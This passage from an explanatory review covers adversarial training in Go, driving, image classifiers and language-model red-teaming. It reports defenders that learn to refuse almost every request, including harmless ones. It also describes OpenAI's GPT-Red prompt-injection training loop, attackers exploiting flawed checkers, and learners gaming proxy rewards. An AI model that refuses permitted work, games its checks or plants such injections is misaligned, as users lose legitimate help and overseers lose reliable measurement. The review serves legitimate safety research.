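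Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This rock-paper-scissors cycle includes a superhuman player, although Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to be rare among the strongest players of such games. Self-play may have missed the weakness because both sides used the same network. If that network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack one, so training games rarely expose the error. Language models that grade their own answers have similar shared blind spots. In Go the final score is always correct, but correct scoring can't fix an error that never affects the outcome of a training game.

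### Three attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as people found new versions of the attack.

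For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the defender's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker against it.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network and trained it from scratch through self-play. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain KataGo's trouble with large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

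The table shows how often attackers beat each defender at different search budgets. No defender had met the attacker in its row during training. The attackers always used 600 visits. Each attacker's training computation is given as a percentage of the defender's and includes the computation used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
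|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original ring attacker | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" attacker | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
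| Same | Independent attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 467% | – | – | 78% |

### The arms race did not cycle

The nine rounds looked successful when the researchers played every version against every other. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat its training opponent more than 95 percent of the time. Attackers also generally beat earlier defenders, so neither side was returning to strategies that the other had already learned to counter.

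The fourth premise, that closed exploits stay closed, therefore held up well. Without planning to, Tseng and colleagues had kept games from every previous round in the defender's training data, and these games probably helped it remember old attacks. Past opponents served a similar purpose in AlphaStar's league.

The fifth premise failed. All nine rounds produced ring attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop. An amateur can defend against it almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The defender learned to handle each version it faced but apparently never learned this general solution.

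The independent attacker shows the failure more clearly because it could not have inherited a ring strategy from the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings, and it trained only against the final defender, yet it too learned to attack rings. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it was winning more than 60 percent of games against the defender at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

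### How much protection did the defences give?

The nine rounds did help at higher search budgets. The independent attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and it had stopped improving with training. Another attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, reached 91 percent at 512 visits but also failed at high budgets. The original attacker had quickly learned to win at high budgets too when it trained against the undefended KataGo.

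But the ninth-round attacker still won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. It had used far more computation than the independent attacker and had trained through all the earlier rounds. If the researchers had tested only the independent attacker at 4,096 visits, the defence would have looked almost complete. A fresh attacker is a much harder test than old opponents, but its failure to win is only weak evidence of safety.

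The defence may also have reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against the final defender, despite never having trained to attack it.

Training on attack positions had similar results. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained version of that attacker won 65 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. The "gift" attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the retrained ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent. Another ring attacker, trained from an existing one for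 only 293 more GPU-days, then won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

New ring attackers won 47, 65 and 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits against networks with 5, 12 and 17 months of this training. One of these results comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. The attackers trained in different ways, so the rising win rates don't prove that KataGo was becoming more vulnerable, but they give little sign that it was close to fixing the weakness.

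Tseng and colleagues remain somewhat hopeful, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster ways to generate attacks would allow many more rounds. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which might find attacks that self-play misses. I think variety matters more than the number of rounds, since training against nine attackers that all used rings did not teach the defender to handle rings in general.

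Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. A retrained attacker beat the vision transformer in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause, and self-play remains a likely one. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for the original KataGo, and needed a lot of search to reach roughly top human level. A deeper transformer might do better.

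### Self-play still beats a fixed opponent

Self-play can still be better than training against a fixed opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained one agent against a single baseline program and another with self-play. The agent without self-play beat the baseline by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7 because it had overfit to its only opponent. The self-play agent beat an opponent it had never met, but the experiment did not include an attacker trained to beat it.

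### Driving policies that transferred

Self-play has transferred much better in simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled up to 150 road users at a time, from pedestrians to heavy trucks. Each had its own destination and its own randomly chosen weights on rewards and penalties, such as the penalties for collisions and running red lights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. No road user could observe another's destination or weights, so the policy had to cope with a wide range of behaviour.

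Without further training, the policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three independent driving benchmarks, which used different maps, traffic and scoring rules. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed these collisions and judged that only five were both the policy's fault and avoidable. The policy was trained without human driving data, though two of the benchmarks used scenarios from real roads.

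The researchers also report an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This figure is weaker evidence about transfer, because the same network controlled every vehicle in that test, with its settings adjusted to favour safety.

The driving results are consistent with the Go results, because the benchmark traffic could be difficult or badly behaved but was not trained to make this particular policy crash. KataGo would also look robust if it faced only ordinary opponents, since it beats nearly all of them. Self-play can therefore produce skills that transfer to new situations while leaving weaknesses that a dedicated attacker can find. Gigaflow's policy may also have benefited from training among varied road users, whereas KataGo's self-play opponents all had the same aim.

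It is also unclear how much of this success depends on opponents that learn. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car during training with a version that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The two performed similarly on average, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates.

In a zero-sum game such as two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent. Driving lacks this guarantee because road users have partly shared interests, and there can be several equilibria whose strategies don't work well together. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, but a driver trained in one system would be dangerous in the other.

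Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured this problem in driving policies trained with a simple reward for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. After billions of steps of self-play alone, the policies collided in 1.0 percent of test scenarios with copies of themselves and 2.7 percent of those with replayed human traffic. They were at fault in 2.1 percent of the scenarios with human traffic. The researchers then added a penalty for departing too far from a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, and the at-fault rate fell to 0.7 percent. With three hours of human data, it was 0.6 percent. The replayed drivers could not react to the policy, so these rates may differ from those in real traffic.

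The payoff rule in driving is also only a proxy for good driving, and self-play doesn't necessarily stop the policy from exploiting it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller policies with a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On one standard set of routes, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. A policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

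This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator. The other cars were also learning, but they had no incentive to punish the manoeuvre unless it risked a collision with them. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar and cannot explain the difference.

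## Adversarial training of image classifiers and its overfitting

KataGo's defenders trained against attackers that stayed frozen for long stretches. In adversarial training of image classifiers, the software computes a new attack on every image at every step, using the classifier's current weights. Because the attacks are always up to date, image classifiers are a favourable test of the fifth premise, that resistance carries over to adversaries not met in training. The payoff rule is also reliable, since a change too small to notice doesn't change an image's correct label.

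### The projected-gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues defined the min-max loss as an average over all possible images. In practice, training uses a fixed set of $n$ images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The condition $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that no colour value in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

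Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes the standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start with no change, or with a random change within the limit.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each colour value, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$.
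3. Cut any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $N$ times.
5. Update the classifier's weights to reduce its loss on the altered image.

Suppose a colour value starts 3 levels above the original, the step size is 2 levels, and the loss always rises with brightness. The difference from the original grows from 3 to 5 to 7 to 9, and step 3 cuts it back to 8. Training with $N$ attack steps takes roughly $N$ times as long as ordinary training.

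This attacker has no weights of its own, so it can't forget an old attack or specialise in one weakness.

### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train deep networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that prolonged adversarial training can make a classifier worse at resisting attacks on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the share of test images that the classifier got wrong under attack. This share fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while the share for training images fell throughout. They called this robust overfitting.

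They found it on four datasets and under two kinds of attack limit. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each colour value, and the $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified under attack.

| Dataset | Best, $\ell_\infty$ | End, $\ell_\infty$ | Best, $\ell_2$ | End, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
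| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

Stopping training early recovers the lost robustness. The TRADES method had reported an error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10, which seemed a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. With the same network and test attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3 percent from plain PGD training by stopping at the best point. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 percent. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer methods. Choosing the stopping point on the test images makes the error look slightly too low, but the effect was small. On a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images gave an error of 46.9 percent, against 46.7 percent for the best point on the test set.

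The overfitting probably occurs because the attack adapts during training while the images stay the same on every pass through the data. The classifier can reduce its loss by memorising how to resist attacks on those images, and this resistance then fails to transfer to new images, even though the attacker uses the same procedure on them. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), empirical studies point to memorisation as one key factor and to sharp loss landscapes, where small changes in the weights raise the loss steeply, as another. The size of the permitted change also matters, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows much milder overfitting with a limit of 2/255 than with larger limits.

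Adding training images helps, as expected if the fixed set of images is the problem. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled automatically, and the best error on the smaller network fell from 46.7 to 40.2 percent. Early stopping was still needed, because the error fluctuated widely late in training and averaged 47.1 percent at the end. No other remedy they tried clearly improved on early stopping. Masking out random patches of each image left a final error of 48.8 percent, blending pairs of images left 49.1 percent, and penalties on large weights left 53 to 55 percent. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks didn't prevent the overfitting either, although larger networks were more robust overall.

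A competing explanation is that robust overfitting comes from the attacker's objective. PGD maximises the classifier's loss, which is a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the attacker and the classifier different objectives, with the attacker maximising the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one. This removed robust overfitting in its experiments. If that result holds widely, a fixed set of images is not enough by itself to cause robust overfitting.

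### When overfitting does no harm

Theorists have tried to establish when a classifier can fit its training images perfectly under attack and still resist attacks on new images. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can happen in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each artificial image in their model has one patch containing a signal that determines the label, and the other patches contain only noise. The main condition is that $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ be large enough, where $N$ is the number of training images and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Halving the SNR therefore quadruples the number of images needed.

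The permitted change $\tau$ must also be small compared with the signal. Under the theorem's conditions, the error under attack on new images is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Suppose this bound is 1 in 100 million without an attack. If the attacker can make changes half as large as the signal, the exponent shrinks to a quarter, and the bound becomes 1 in 100. Once the attacker can make changes as large as the signal, no classifier can get its error under attack below 25 percent. Experiments with up to 22 artificial training images matched the predicted boundary between harmless and harmful overfitting, as did tests on real images with added noise.

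The labels in that model are always correct. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study the opposite case, in which some of the variation in the labels is pure noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be the squared error that this noise makes unavoidable, $\hat R_0$ the squared error on unaltered training data, $\rho$ the size of the attack and $Λ$ the steepest rate at which the predictor's output can change. The error under attack is then higher on new data than on the training data by at least

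$$\sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + Λ\rho\Big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R_0 = 0.04$ and $Λ\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. A predictor that fits the noise in its training data has higher error on new data, because the noise there is different. This doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training, because the same formula gives a larger lower bound, 0.21, when there is no attack, and the bound falls to zero when $Λ\rho$ reaches 0.3.

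The two results are compatible because overfitting can be harmless when labels are clean, the signal is strong and there are plenty of images, but is harmful when labels are noisy. The large rise in error on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 suggests that the standard experiments don't meet the conditions for harmless overfitting.

### Disabling the attacker

A different failure appears when developers save computation by giving the attacker only one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every colour value by the full amount allowed. This attack works well if the loss rises in roughly a straight line, but the classifier's weights determine the shape of the loss.

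In a simplified example, an image has one colour value, and raising it by 8 levels fools the classifier but lowering it by 8 does not. At first, the loss at the original image increases with the value, so the attacker raises the value and succeeds. Training can then teach the classifier the right answer for the brighter image, or it can bend the loss very close to the original so that it slopes the other way. In the second case, the attacker lowers the value and fails, but raising it by 8 would still fool the classifier.

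Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that one-step training has both solutions. In the bad one,

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{one step}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

so the attacker reports a low loss although much more damaging changes exist. Distorting gradients in this way is known as gradient masking. They examined an ImageNet classifier trained against a one-step attack. The attack caused errors on 69.6 percent of images with an ordinary network of the same design but only 26.6 percent with the trained one, close to its 22 percent error on unaltered images. Then they moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, to escape the bend in the loss. The error rose to 64.8 percent.

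The classifier had also made the attacker worse in general. Changes computed on the trained network caused errors on 31.1 percent of images when the team applied them to another, undefended network, compared with 39.2 percent for changes computed on the ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues describe it. The comparison is apt because the proxy is the damage the attacker does, and the learner reduces it by weakening the attacker. The exploitation happens even though the payoff rule is sound and the attacker responds to every update, because the learner controls the information that the attacker uses.

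To fix this, they made part of the adversary static by mixing in attacks computed on other, already trained networks, whose gradients the learner couldn't influence. They then tested the classifier with attacks computed on networks not used in training. The highest error fell from 40.8 to about 34 percent, and from 34.5 to 27.0 percent for a second design. This is some evidence against the first premise, since a fixed source of attacks gave better protection than an adaptive one that the learner could manipulate. Multi-step attackers with access to the classifier's own weights still did about as well as before.

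### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that training against a one-step attack can work if the attack starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step attack that restarted ten times.

| Attack used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
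| One step from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

They named this collapse to zero "catastrophic overfitting". It differs from robust overfitting, in which a classifier gradually gets worse at resisting strong attacks on new images but still resists them on its training images. In catastrophic overfitting, the classifier suddenly loses its resistance to strong attacks, even on its training images.

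Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that the classifier needs to see changes of every size up to the limit. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this variety isn't crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average. A straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. This explanation fits the failure of the 16-level step. It also predicts trouble when the permitted change is larger, as the paper found. A random start may only postpone the collapse, though. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

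Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in much finer detail by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these records, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 percent. The one-step attack had pointed in nearly the same direction as the stronger attack, but their cosine similarity fell from 0.82 to zero. Accuracy under a three-step attack was 86 percent after the collapse, so that attack also failed to reveal the weakness.

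Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed version. The training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its level along the whole path, but the classifier lost 69 to 77 percent of its robustness. The collapsed weights were therefore not much better by the training objective, and optimizing that objective did almost nothing to move the weights away from them.

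To prevent collapse, Pan tests the classifier after every pass with a ten-step attack on held-out images, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops sharply. Pan's training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, accuracy reached 50.5 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The test works because training doesn't use the ten-step attack, and so doesn't reward the classifier for misleading it.

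More attack steps make gradient masking harder but may not rule it out. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training has the same bad solution. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the creators of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defences in 2020 and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. As with Go programs, defences have to be tested with attacks from outside the training loop.

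### Attacks of a different type

A min-max guarantee covers only the permitted changes, and the usual limits permit quite different ones. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values. Under the common $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255, an attacker can move a single value by 128 levels, 16 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. Under that $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker can move all 3,072 values by 8 levels each, which produces an $\ell_2$ change about 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ limit. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so a guarantee against one does not cover the other. Spatial changes fall outside both limits. For example, shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel can turn black values white along every sharp edge, though people would hardly notice.

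According to Talluri's summary, MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average results had improved. Some of this failure may come from the strongest settings rather than from unfamiliar types of attack. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models against several types of attack found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

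Resistance can also fail to carry over to new object categories. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions and can therefore classify objects it never trained on. They kept the model's weights fixed and adversarially trained only a short learned prompt. As training continued, loss under attack stayed steady for the categories used in training but rose for the others.

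Chen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which they illustrate with a made-up task where two classes differ by 3 units in a meaningful feature and by 6 in an incidental one. An adversarially trained model relies on the incidental feature because its wider margin is harder for an attacker to cross. When that feature is reversed in new classes, accuracy under attack falls to zero. Adversarial training thus favours features that are hard to attack, whether or not they define the category. Their remedy trains decoy prompts to pick up the shortcuts and pushes the main prompt away from them, which substantially improved robustness on new categories.

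### Robustness and its cost in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 93.6 percent of unaltered images right and 75.3 percent under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit. The accuracy under attack is a large improvement on the 56.8 percent that Rice and colleagues got from early stopping in 2020, especially since AutoAttack is a harder test than the one they used. An attacker can still change the answer on about a fifth of the images the classifier would otherwise get right.

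Bunzel focuses on how much this robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The study covers 186 models published from 2018 to 2024 and listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It compares each one with the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset and with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, and its last two columns show how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are on ordinary images.

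| Dataset and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Behind best classifier | Behind similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with similar designs better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, though about half of those matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average reduction ranges from 4 to 14 points. The ten most robust models on each list do better than average but still trail the best ordinary classifier by 6 to 21 points. A min-max objective makes this kind of trade by design, as it did with the two driving policies on night tracks. Whether the trade serves the true aim depends on how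 often the system will face an attacker.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

Many researchers hoped that a classifier trained to ignore changes people can't see would rely on the features people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave the resulting image different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

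People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the others predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time. Each classifier predicted a person's choice 49 to 51 percent of the time, about as well as a coin toss, and did no better on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

Every choice had to match one classifier in the pair and contradict the other, so the four classifiers' average score was bound to be about 50 percent. It is more informative that none of the four stood out, because a classifier that shared people's categories would have scored about 86 percent, according to the team's simulations.

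Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often. The gap between about 50 and 67 percent shows how much of a classifier's disagreement with people appears only when someone searches for images that target it.

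Reznik and colleagues don't think adversarial training has failed on its own terms here. The training objective constrains the classifier only in a small neighbourhood around each natural image. These pictures lie outside those neighbourhoods, where the objective doesn't directly determine the boundaries between categories.

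## Red-team loops for language models

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately writing attacks on it. Almost any text could be an attack, so a judge has to decide whether each attack was fair and whether the model's reply was a failure. With image classifiers, a program can check whether an altered image is a permitted attack, because the attacker works within an exact limit. All five premises matter in a red-team loop, because the judge can make mistakes, the attacker and the model can both exploit those mistakes, and the finished model will face attackers who took no part in its training.

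### Loops with human attackers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early loop of this kind, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The goal was a system that could continue a short story without injuring any of the characters. A language model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. A failure meant that the classifier let such a sentence through.

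The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote attacks unaided. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score. Other contractors labelled all the results.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The remaining failures were also milder, and more often implied an injury than described one. The improvement appeared only under attack, since on ordinary stories the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples. But the contractors attacked in the same ways as during training, and at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor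 could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a red-team loop for 20 rounds. Their model decided whether a paragraph implied a given statement. Crowd workers wrote the statements under three conditions: with no model to fool, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model, but only if other workers chose the intended answer without seeing it. This check kept them from earning bonuses for wrong or ambiguous answers.

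Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements, written without a model, gave the most accurate results. But by round 20, training on statements aimed at the retrained model led to 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary statements, even though about 10 percent fewer of them had passed the check. Training on statements aimed at the fixed model led to an error rate between the two. Earlier studies had stopped after one to three rounds, which may explain why their results were mixed.

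So an adaptive contest can improve general competence as well as resistance to attack. But the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to new texts.

### How GPT-Red trains

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to do the job. It mainly writes prompt injections, texts that trick a model into following instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides the instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI describes the training loop as follows:

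1. Sample a task and one of several defender models.
2. Choose one place that the attacker may edit, such as a single search result, and give it a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks, try them on the defender and revise them in light of what the defender did.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the limits, using programs and other language models. An invalid attack earns zero.
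5. Put the attack in place and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The two rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites. A defender that abandons its task stops the attack but misses the reward for completing the task.

Step 4 is meant to protect the third premise, that the adversary gains only by exposing real failures. It only partly succeeds, because the attacker can also exploit the program that checks whether the defender broke a rule. In one task, the defender had to avoid certain symbols, but the checker also flagged characters from some writing systems, so a harmless request for a reply in one of those languages counted as a successful attack. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. According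 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a later version of these tests has grading that is less ambiguous and harder to exploit. The people running the loop had to make this fix because neither model could learn to change the payoff rule.

OpenAI also tested whether it matters that the attacker learns. It trained defenders against a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also try its attacks on the defender first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender facing the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections. Training also didn't cycle back to earlier, weaker attacks. When the researchers played saved versions against one another, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, old or new.

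### Attackers that keep using one strategy

A contest between attacker and defender can avoid cycles and still explore too few attacks, as in the Go arms race, where all nine rounds produced ring attacks. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, not for variety, so once a strategy works, the attacker uses it more and eventually stops trying others. This resembles mode collapse in image generators.

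In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. Training against many defenders restored variety. For example, strategy A might work 80 percent of the time on one defender and 10 percent on another, while strategy B does the reverse. An attacker facing only the first defender can always use A and succeed 80 percent of the time. Against both, always using A succeeds only 45 percent of the time on average, so the attacker does better by probing each defender and choosing accordingly.

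OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. Attacks found against one defender did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor them. Because the defenders could not adapt, the variety in attacks came from their different weaknesses.

Adaptation can also help by making attacks more varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives rare tactics less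 weight, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender.

A learning defender doesn't guarantee this variety, though. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained separate attacker and defender models using AdvGRPO. This method is based on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request. The researchers tried two methods of keeping its word choice less predictable, but an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. One increased variety slightly and was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding attacks whose strategies differ from those of recent attacks.

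### Refusing everything

The defender's easiest exploit is to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues saw nearly this with LLM-LAT, an earlier method that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. It made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly resistant to harmful requests, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered on one benchmark from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

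Theory alone doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues consider a game in which a reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1, with a bare refusal scoring 0. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it. They prove that at equilibrium, every reply scores at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would choose it, and the defender would do better by refusing. They present this as a safety guarantee, since a score of 0 or more counts as safe. But the guarantee depends on training reaching equilibrium and on the reward model being right about what is safe, and a defender that refuses everything also meets it.

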